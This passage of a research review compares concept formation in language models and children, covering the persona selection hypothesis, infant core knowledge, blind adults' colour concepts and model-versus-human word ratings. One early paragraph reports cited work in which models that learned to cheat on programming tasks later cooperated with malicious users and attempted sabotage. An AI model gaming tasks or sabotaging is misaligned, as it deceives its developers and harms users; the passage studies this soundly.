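These findings fit a hypothesis called the persona selection model. To predict text, a model has to predict what many kinds of speakers would say next, so pretraining teaches it to represent many characters. Post-training then selects one of them, or a blend, and refines it into the Assistant. If this is right, pretraining text determines most of the concepts a chat model has and how they are arranged, and post-training mainly determines which ones it applies to itself.

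Steering base models provides the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the chat model's axis already had a related meaning in them. The emotion vectors also support it: the same vectors track the emotions of users, fictional characters and the Assistant, as one would expect if the Assistant were one more character. Tice and colleagues' finding that pretraining text about well-behaved AI systems reduces misbehaviour also fits the hypothesis.

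The hypothesis also predicts that training one behaviour will bring out others that belong to the same kind of character. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. A character who cheats might well do these things too. But the models could also have learned something simpler, such as giving less weight to what the developer intended, without representing a character.

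One objection is that researchers who look for human emotions and familiar roles will describe what they find in those terms. The directions that distinguish the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the answers, but it could also contain distinctions that don't match any human character.

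The hypothesis is also hard to test because the word "refines" fits almost any result. Suppose a crosscoder finds a chat-only feature for the limits of the model's own knowledge. A supporter can say that post-training refined the character of a cautious human expert, while a critic can say that it built something new. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters have to specify in advance which features the base model should already have. The chat-only features found by Minder and colleagues would be a good place to start, since their method doesn't settle whether each one is new.

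The character may also not be a single thing inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting representation of a speaker's emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one. The emotion vectors represent the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the model can attend to earlier tokens for information about emotions. A consistent Assistant could therefore result from many separate computations that draw on the same conversation. This is compatible with selection, but it makes the question of which character was selected less precise than it sounds.

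The hypothesis is hardest to defend for reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Preference feedback and example answers reward a model for sounding like a certain kind of speaker. When training rewards only success on checkable tasks, it can favour any internal distinction that helps, even one no human writer ever made.

A network can in principle learn concepts in this way. The small Transformers that Fu and colleagues trained only on addition, with no ordinary text, developed remainder classes. Bayazit and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies outside traditional human knowledge. But neither case began with a pretrained language model. A model that already has thousands of useful concepts may improve faster by recombining them than by learning new ones, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the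 model already sometimes produces.

The available evidence mostly suggests that reinforcement learning reuses existing concepts. It hardly changed the clusters in Tulu 3, and emotion vectors derived from ordinary stories were active in Claude's reinforcement learning tasks. The "panicked" vector was active when software was stuck or data seemed contradictory, and the "frustrated" vector when an interface malfunctioned. But the first result comes from one model with 8 billion weights, tested on Wikipedia text, and the second from a search that could find only emotions. A longer run could reuse existing concepts at first and develop new ones later, much as Pythia's features kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off.

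Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning creates new concepts by saving checkpoints throughout a long run and training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the first and last. For each feature that appeared only at the end, they could run the same texts through the base model and fit a probe for the same distinction. If the probe succeeded, the base model already carried the information, though perhaps only because it was obvious from the text. If neither linear nor more flexible probes succeeded, the concept would probably be new. Training another copy of the model on written solutions to the same tasks would then show whether the concept required reinforcement learning or only practice at the tasks.

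## What is inborn, experienced and corrected in human concepts

Children also acquire concepts from several sources, and these might be compared to a language model's. The brain's inborn structure would correspond to the architecture, the child's experience to the pretraining text, and correction by adults to human feedback. If the match were close, studies of children could help show which concepts a network needs built in and which it can learn.

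### What infants expect of objects

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have core knowledge, a few early systems that each deal with one domain, such as objects, agents or number. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, infants expect objects to be solid and permanent and agents to pursue goals efficiently.

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at a scene. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes a method in which researchers show an infant one scene repeatedly until it loses interest, then show it a different one. If the infant looks longer again, it can probably tell the two scenes apart.

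Kellman and Spelke used this method in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983). Four-month-olds watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The researchers then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, even though these matched what had been visible before. They had apparently taken the moving ends to be parts of one object.

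Four months is plenty of time to learn this. In 1990, Slater and others found that newborns did the opposite and looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen only two separate pieces. In the looking-time studies cited in *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, the first signs of core abilities appeared at an average age of 0.198 years, or about ten weeks. An infant who is awake for eight hours a day has had nearly 600 hours of experience by then.

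Researchers cannot raise infants without ordinary objects, but they can control what a chick sees from hatching. In *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) raised chicks alone with a cardboard triangle, to which they became attached. A few days later, the chicks preferred a partly covered triangle to one with a piece missing. *Are prime numbers special?* notes that researchers have found core systems in various animal species and human cultures. An evolutionary origin is therefore plausible, although in humans the ability may need time to mature or some experience.

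Looking times can show that an infant makes a distinction but not that the infant uses it, a weakness they share with linear probes. Infants begin to reach reliably for hidden objects at about nine months, but they look longer at impossible events involving such objects months earlier. Poor arm control may explain some of the delay.

### Building exact numbers

Infants seem to have two ways of representing number. They can keep track of up to about three individual objects and compare larger groups approximately, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Xu and Spelke found in 2000 that six-month-olds distinguished 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12.

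In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey proposes how children learn what number words mean. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four, five" as a rhyme. The child gives one toy when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later the child learns what "two" means, and later still "three". In Carey's account, the child then notices that each next word in the list means one more object, and extends this pattern to the rest of the list. The memorised words are placeholders at first and get their meanings from their order.

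Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that the child's evidence also fits other number systems, such as one whose words start again after some point, as the months do after December. "The next word means one more" holds there too, until the list starts again. To rule this out, the child must already assume that numbers never repeat, which is part of what Carey wants to explain. The objection shows that the counting list can't supply the whole concept, though not that the assumption is inborn.

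Carey's account predicts that people without a counting list should have trouble with exact large numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers. Speakers sometimes used the word once translated as "one" for as many as six objects. When the researchers laid out a row of spools, participants matched it with the same number of balloons almost perfectly. They made more mistakes when the researchers hid the row or dropped the objects into a can one at a time. They could therefore recognise an exact match without number words, but had trouble remembering an exact quantity.

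Pirahã speakers also have little use for exact numbers in daily life, so their difficulty with matching larger sets might come from culture rather than language. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen and others studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language but lived among people who count and use money. They too failed to match sets of more than three objects reliably. But Butterworth and others reported in 2008 that Australian children whose languages have few number words did as well as English-speaking children on several number tasks. Number words probably make exact quantities much easier to remember and compare, but some exact reasoning is possible without them.

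### Can anyone learn a basic concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a basic concept. He assumed that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it. Suppose "flurg" means "green or square". A learner might first guess that it means "green", see someone call a red square a flurg, and then try "green or square". But the learner can't form either hypothesis without already having the concept of green. On this view, learning can combine existing concepts but can't supply the first ones.

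Fodor also held that most everyday concepts, such as carburettor, can't be defined in simpler terms. If so, they aren't combinations of simpler concepts, and nobody can learn them by testing hypotheses. He was willing to conclude that they are in some sense inborn, which most philosophers and psychologists find hard to believe.

An empiricist can reject the first assumption. In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that concepts come from stored perceptions. A child who has seen many dogs could develop a way of detecting them without forming a hypothesis about dogs. Neural networks show that something like this is possible. The small Transformers that Fu and colleagues trained on addition started from random weights and developed classes for odd and even numbers, although they contained no stated hypothesis about parity.

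Fodor could reply that adjusting weights is only a causal process and not learning. A concept could then be acquired without being either learned in his sense or inborn, so his argument would no longer support nativism. He could also say that the network had the concept all along because its weights could be set to produce it. But every network would then start with every concept it could ever acquire, and calling a concept "inborn" would not distinguish it from any other. The networks undermine the claim that no other kind of learning is possible, though they don't show how children learn.

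### Colour and appearance without sight

Studying people born without a sense is the closest human equivalent to removing material from a training corpus. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) explain in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that colour is an especially strict test because only sight gives access to it. By contrast, a blind person can learn about shape by touch and can connect "staring" with effort and attention.

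Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour, then correlated the two groups' sortings. They also scored how easily sighted people described their piles. The score is higher when people use few words and choose the same ones.

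| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though it is the easiest property to describe, so they probably weren't mainly remembering what others had told them. Their errors suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55% said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do. (Sharks do have tiny scales, but most sighted participants said they have skin.) When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only mammal, while most sighted participants chose the parrot.

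But even though a crow's colour is easy to describe, people may rarely mention it because everyone they talk to can see it. Ostarek and Bottini note that sighted people's talk is an unreliable source of information about animals' colours, so blind people may have had few descriptions to remember.

A later study, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues' *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), tested understanding as well as facts. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but the two groups made similar judgements about whether two objects of the same kind would have the same colour. Both distinguished natural things, such as lemons, from manufactured ones, and considered whether an object's colour serves a purpose. They reasoned similarly about invented objects, whose colours nobody could have described to them. Even a wrong answer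 can reflect this understanding. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a blind participant who thought that polar bears are black and gave a coherent reason.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, found similar reasoning about how many colours an object has. Blind and sighted participants both estimated that a fairy-tale book has more colours than an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours attract their attention. The blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how much having many colours helps each object do its job.

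These results don't rule out learning from word statistics. Lewis and others showed in 2019 that word embeddings partly predict how blind people sort animals, even by colour. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues point out in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (2024) that such embeddings have no explicit inference procedure but can still contain the knowledge that inference would produce. A text-only version of GPT-4 also gave estimates similar to people's in Hauptman and colleagues' task. Blind people's explanations suggest that they reason causally, but people can also give such explanations for judgements they reached in another way.

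Blind people can know what colour something is without using colour to organise their concepts. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier work by Connolly and others in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables. Unlike sighted people, they didn't use colour when they sorted the same items into groups.

Blind and sighted people arrange the colours themselves much more similarly. Blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025) summarises two brain-imaging studies in which a visual area that processes colour encoded these similarities only in sighted people. In blind people, only areas associated with abstract knowledge encoded them. Language can evidently convey much of the arrangement without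 reproducing how sighted people's brains encode it.

### First words for things a child can't perceive

Adults have had decades to learn from conversation, so the effects of a missing sense may be greater in early childhood. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used parents' reports to compare the words of 36 blind children with those of 72 sighted children. It matched each blind child with two sighted children whose vocabularies were the same size.

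Some blind children said words such as "blue" and "see", but fewer did so than sighted children. In Campbell and colleagues' statistical model, the ratio of sighted to blind children's odds of saying a word was 7.08 times as high for the ten most visual words as for auditory words. The paper describes this as sighted children being 7.08 times more likely to say the visual words, although the figure compares odds rather than probabilities. The groups didn't differ reliably on auditory or abstract words, so the blind children's difficulty was specific to words for things they couldn't perceive.

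The results for deaf children are less clear. Twenty children with cochlear implants, which give partial access to sound, said fewer of the tested words than hearing children with equally large vocabularies. But the gap was no larger for auditory words than for visual ones. The implants may explain this, and the children had also started hearing both sounds and speech late. Among deaf children who used American Sign Language, auditory signs were much rarer than visual ones, whether the children had signed from birth or started later. However, the test had only six auditory signs, including "radio" and "hearing aid", which children might learn late for other reasons.

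Parents' reports of what a child says can't show what the child understands. The results suggest that perception makes some words easier to learn, but the evidence from adults shows that people can learn much of what those words mean without it.

### What parents correct

Brown and Hanlon (1970), in *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech*, examined recordings of three children talking with their parents. The parents' approval depended mainly on whether a statement was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. When a girl said of her mother "He a girl", the mother agreed. When another child called a lighthouse an "animal farmhouse" in a grammatical sentence, her mother objected.

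Linguists have often cited this finding as evidence that children need inborn knowledge of grammar. But parents do give direct feedback on concepts, even when they ignore grammar. A parent who objects to "farmhouse" is correcting how the child classifies a building.

Parents correct grammar indirectly. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman found in 1984 that mothers repeated about 20% of their two-year-olds' ungrammatical sentences, often with the error fixed, and about 12% of their grammatical ones. If a child has no idea whether a sentence is correct, one repetition raises the probability of an error from 50% to 20/(20 + 12), or about 63%. Marcus calculated in 1993 that a child relying on such signals might have to say the same sentence 85 times to be confident that it was wrong.

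This calculation treats a parent's reply as a yes-or-no signal, but the reply also contains a better sentence. *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003) followed five children learning English or French. The parents reformulated sentences with errors more often than they repeated correct ones, and the children sometimes used the corrected words in their next reply. A child who says "he falled" and hears "yes, he fell" gets the right form as well as a hint that something was wrong. In this respect, a reformulation is closer to instruction tuning than to preference feedback.

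### Evolution, curiosity and timing

A newborn's brain differs from a network with random weights because evolution has already adapted it to a world of objects and other people. Unlike pretraining, however, evolution can't set each connection individually, because the genome is too small to store them all. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, which leaves less than one bit for every 16,000 connections. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that genes must instead encode compact rules for wiring the brain, which can still produce useful behaviour with little or no learning. Inborn structure is therefore more specific than a Transformer's architecture but much less detailed than a base model's weights.

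Children also influence what they learn from. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to pass through a wall. These infants then learned a new fact about the ball more readily than infants who had seen the wall stop it. When given the ball to play with, they tended to bang it, as if to test whether it was solid, while infants who had seen it seem to float tended to drop it. In standard pretraining, a surprising sentence also changes a language model's weights more than a predictable one, but the model can't select more text on the subject.

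Once children can talk, they can ask about whatever confuses them. Adults do this too, and *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people ask for clarification more often when a conversation turns to abstract ideas. Someone who asks what "justice" means gets an explanation aimed at what they don't understand. In preference training, by contrast, the developer usually chooses the prompts, and the rater judges the answer without knowing what the model has misunderstood.

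Children and language models also differ in when they are corrected. A child who calls a whale a fish may hear the right word immediately and can apply it to every whale they see later. A language model usually receives preference feedback only after pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested earlier feedback by labelling pretraining text as good or bad, using automatic scores instead of human ratings. The resulting models produced less unwanted text than models that received the feedback only after pretraining. The experiment measured what the models wrote, so it does not show whether early correction also changes how a model organizes its concepts.

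## Testing models and people on the same concepts

People born blind learn a good deal about colour through language. A model trained only on text is a more extreme case, because it has no senses or body. Comparing how people and models answer the same questions about the same words may show which parts of human concepts text can convey.

### Rating words by sense and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The words appear in two collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven properties that don't refer to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500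 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body. The models received matching instructions, such as to rate how much people experience "flower" by smelling.

People also disagree with each other, so the researchers used agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no reliable sign that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

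| Properties | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Actions | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for every success on the senses and actions.

Xu and colleagues also compared which words models and people rate similarly. They treated each word's ratings as a vector, measured the distances between words, and correlated a model's distances with each person's. They describe agreement as highest for non-sensorimotor properties, lower for the senses and lowest for actions, but the two families of models differ. In OpenAI's models, agreement was only 0.13 standard deviations lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor properties, but 1.87 lower for actions. In Google's models, agreement was more than two standard deviations lower for both the senses and actions than for non-sensorimotor properties, with no significant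 difference between senses and actions.

People also agree less with each other about actions than about the senses. In Trott and Bergen's *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026), a typical person's ratings correlated with the average of other people's ratings at about 0.64 for the senses and slightly under 0.5 for actions. This limits how well any model can match people on actions. But the models still mostly fell short of the benchmark in the table, which allows for this disagreement.

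Single words are also ambiguous, so someone who rates "table" may be thinking of furniture or of a table of data. Trott and Bergen therefore collected ratings of 112 words in four sentences each, and report that GPT-4's ratings agreed reasonably well with people's when the prompt included the sentences.

### Adding images

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If the images helped, they should have helped most with properties related to sight. In the human ratings, how easily people can imagine something correlates at 0.69 with how strongly they experience it by sight, while how strongly they experience it by taste correlates with sight at only 0.01. The strength of each property's correlation with sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over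 PaLM. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, GPT-3.5's visual ratings correlated with people's at 0.27, and GPT-4's at 0.76.

This pattern is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Training on images also doesn't guarantee human-like ratings. In another study, which used different prompts, visual ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, correlated at −0.08 with people's. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from images in similarity judgements.

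In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), Ciaccio and Rinaldi accept that language alone gives an impoverished version of concepts closely tied to the body. They suggest adding models of sound or smell to test whether these senses contribute anything beyond language and vision. They also ask how far anyone can separate language from sensory experience, since people put their sensations into words. A text-only model can therefore learn about the smell of a flower from descriptions by people who have smelled one.

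### What training on human ratings adds

The poor result for GPT-4o-mini comes from *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026). Before fine-tuning, the distances between words in the model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the distances in people's ratings. The researchers then trained the model on nearly 26,000 English ratings, which covered 2,358 words for all eleven senses and actions. The correlation rose to 0.72 on 1,572 other words.

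They trained another copy on Dutch ratings that covered only the six senses. On English words, this copy reached a correlation of 0.58. Its correlation for actions alone rose from 0.105 to 0.345, although the Dutch ratings did not cover actions.

The ratings almost certainly didn't supply the missing facts about the new words. A model can't learn that shouting involves the mouth from how strongly people associate "apple" with sight. If the trained model gives "shouter" a high rating for the mouth, it must already have had some information about shouting. The training probably taught it what the questions meant and how people use the scale. Some of the transfer from senses to actions could also come from overlap between the properties, since things with a strong taste usually involve the mouth.

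Wu and colleagues interpret their results as a reorganisation of the model's semantic space, but they measured only the model's answers, so they can't distinguish this from a change in how the model uses the rating scale. One of their reasons is that the words for which the model's ratings were closest to people's before training were not the same ones afterwards. A change in how the model uses the scale could also produce this result. Suppose the model answers 3 to everything before training. Its ratings are then closest to people's for the words that people rate near 3. Once it learns to use the whole scale, its ratings will be closest for other words, even if its internal concepts haven't changed.

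A linear probe fitted to the original model's activations would be a better test. If the probe could predict people's ratings of new words, the information would have been present before training. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) takes a similar approach with word embeddings, and cites earlier studies in which embeddings correlated with people's sensory and bodily ratings.

A model that can use knowledge in one task may also make little use of it in another. Wu and colleagues trained a third copy on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception, but its ratings improved only slightly. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that models recovered the bodily and other experiences behind abstract concepts when asked directly. When the models produced words freely, their correlation with people was at most 0.37, compared with over 0.9 among people. These results suggest that a good part of the gap between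 models and people comes from how models use their knowledge rather than from whether they have it.

### Training on what one child hears

The models in these comparisons learned from far more words than any child hears. In *Baby Scale* (2026), Feng, Tan and Frank trained small models on speech recorded in children's homes. Children aged 6 to 36 months wore cameras, and a program transcribed the speech around them. The transcripts used for training came from 20 English-speaking families and totaled 2.8 million tokens. The researchers trained a separate model on each family's transcripts and others on mixtures.

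They tested grammar by asking which of two sentences a model found more probable. The same method tested whether a model expects an invented kind of animal to share the properties of its category, and whether it can tell plausible everyday events from implausible ones. Guessing gives 50% on all three. For word similarity, they correlated the models' judgements with people's. They kept only questions whose words all appeared in the recordings. These are the results for GPT-2 with 124 million weights, averaged over five seeds:

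| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity | Category properties | Everyday events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.84 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Models trained on more data improved at grammar but not at knowledge of everyday events. A child may hear 100,000 to a million words a month, so even the largest set of transcripts from one family covers at most a few months of speech. This result doesn't show that a child's full language input lacks such knowledge. But parents have little reason to say that a dropped cup falls, because the child can see it fall. Models trained on larger amounts of artificial dialogue written by GPT-4 improved more on meaning and world knowledge. GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of text, and its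 dialogues may state things that parents leave unsaid.

Any advantage that speech to children has for learning some concepts may belong to spoken language in general. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on equal amounts of speech to children, adult conversation, general written English and Wikipedia, then tested whether the models could choose the verb that fits a sentence. Shuffling the words within each training sentence damaged verb learning in every case, but less for the two kinds of speech than for writing.

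### How quickly words accumulate

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asked whether each hour of language teaches an older child more than a younger one. He used checklists on which parents had repeatedly marked the words their child says. The data cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. His model of a child's progress is

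log-odds of saying a word = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H − δ,

where t is the child's age, a₀ is a reference age, ξ is the child's general efficiency, H is a fixed number of waking hours and δ is the word's difficulty. The exponent κ is the important quantity. If κ is 1, the odds rise in proportion to the language the child has heard, so every hour counts equally. If κ is larger, later hours count for more.

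The estimates of κ in the five datasets ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 20% chance of saying a given word at 20 months. By 22 months, the child's age has increased by a factor of 1.1. With a κ of 1, the chance rises to about 22%. With a κ of 11, the odds are multiplied by 1.1¹¹, or 2.9, and the chance rises to about 42%.

Hearing more speech as they grow can't alone explain this acceleration in children. If it did, a κ of 11 would mean that a child had heard about 2,000 times as much language by 24 months as by 12. Part of the high κ could come from counting age from birth. If useful word learning began only at 10 months, the same growth between 20 and 22 months would correspond to a κ of slightly under 6, still far above 1.

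For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how quickly each word became predictable, and the values of κ clustered around 1, which means that learning did not accelerate. Because the training repeated the same text several times, he also trained separate models on amounts from half a million to 24 million words. These models showed no acceleration either.

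The two measurements differ because saying a word requires more than predicting it. A child may understand "spoon" for months before saying it, and improvements in speech could raise κ without any change in concepts. Frank also points to faster processing, better memory and the use of known words to work out new ones. The child may also often have the concept before hearing the word, from handling many spoons, while the model has to learn both from the same sentences. The comparison is good evidence that the learning curves differ, but it can't show which of these causes is responsible.

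### Feedback in conversation

Children also get replies to what they say, which pretraining on transcripts doesn't provide. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 135 million weights on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. BabyLM is a yearly challenge to train models on 10 or 100 million words.

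They then tried two kinds of feedback. For DPO, the preferred answer was a child's real reply to a caregiver, and the rejected answer was a random reply with the same number of words. For PPO, the model wrote its own replies and received a reward for each. The researchers tried four ways of scoring a reply: the words it shared with a larger model's reply, its similarity in meaning to that reply, a language model's rating of it, and the probability the larger model assigned to it.

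| Test | Before feedback | DPO | PPO, range over four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the real reply | 64.3% | 68.4% | 60.6–63.7% |
| Grammar | 56.1% | 55.6% | 55.1–56.4% |
| Category properties | 51.6% | 51.5% | 50.7–51.6% |
| Everyday events | 50.2% | 50.1% | 49.6–50.8% |

DPO improved only the skill it directly trained, and PPO made the model slightly worse at that skill. Neither had much effect on grammar or on the two tests closest to concepts. The model was already near chance on those two tests, so it had little conceptual knowledge for feedback to bring out.

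This is weak evidence about parental correction. Brown and Hanlon found that parents' approval depends mainly on whether a child's statement is true, and none of the four rewards measures truth. A model could earn a high reward for calling a whale a fish if the sentence suited the conversation. A fairer test would show the model a scene, have it name what is there, and correct its mistakes.

### Expectations before training

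Children hear a limited amount of language that fits many grammars, yet they settle on much the same one. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language. Language models have no such constraints built in, so some researchers have treated their success at learning grammar as a counterexample.

If people have these constraints, there should be languages that no child could learn naturally. Chomsky has argued that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones, and so can't tell us anything about the human capacity for language. Kallini and colleagues tested his claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary and altered English. In some altered versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence or reversed part of it. In another, they placed the marker for singular or plural a fixed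 number of words after the verb, although no known language has a rule based on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

Random shuffling destroys information, so any learner would find shuffled text harder to predict. The counting rule is a better test. In a reply, Hunter objected that Kallini and colleagues compared it with a version that puts the marker right beside the verb. Hunter argued that they should have compared it with a rule that moves the marker past a whole phrase, since human grammars rely on phrases. Without that comparison, the models might simply prefer the marker to be close to the verb.

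Later experiments with more languages gave mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than an impossible one made by altering it, but that its scores didn't cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv and colleagues, 2025) found that in most cases GPT-2 learned real languages and their impossible counterparts about equally well. GPT-2 therefore learns some languages more easily than others, but there is little reason to think the same ones are easier for a child.

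McCoy and Griffiths took the opposite approach and built a bias toward certain patterns into a network before training it on any English. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), they specified which kinds of pattern should be likely and generated many small artificial languages accordingly. They trained the network on one language after another, adjusting its starting weights after each so that it would learn the next from fewer examples. The network could then learn new artificial languages from little data, and it also learned aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences.

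This method changes a network's initial biases without changing its architecture or the English text it later learns from. Researchers could use it to test proposals about infants. For example, they could give one of two networks a bias toward treating objects as persistent, then train both on the same child's recordings. McCoy and Griffiths worked with patterns in language, so this would be a new use of the method. If the network with the bias learned better, that would show that the bias helps, but not that infants are born with it.

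### What a match can prove

If a model learns a concept from text alone, that refutes the claim that no learner could acquire the concept without a body or inborn knowledge. It doesn't show that children learn the concept the same way. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that systems can perform equally well through different internal processes. She proposes that language models could serve as models of adult understanding, but explicitly not of how children learn.

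Even the claim about sufficiency depends on the training text. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out that some BabyLM entries were trained on the same 100 million words ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Speech to children made up only about 10% of one winning model's training text. Such a model shows what a learner can do with a limited amount of distinct text, which is a weaker result than showing that it can learn from a child's experience.

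A mismatch between a model's ratings and people's is just as easy to overinterpret. GPT-4o-mini seemed from its visual ratings to know almost nothing about sight, but training on nearly 26,000 examples brought those ratings much closer to people's, even though it gave the model no new way to see. Researchers need to rule out that a model misunderstood the question before they conclude that it lacks a concept because it lacks a body.

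The course of learning can be more informative than the final score. A child and a model might both end up with 500 words, but Frank's curves suggest that they got there differently. Errors can also be informative. A text-only model might say that hippos have fur, as many blind adults did. If it stopped making this mistake when researchers removed the passages that link mammals with fur from its training data, that would be evidence that it had made a similar inference. If the mistake persisted, the model had probably learned it from something else.
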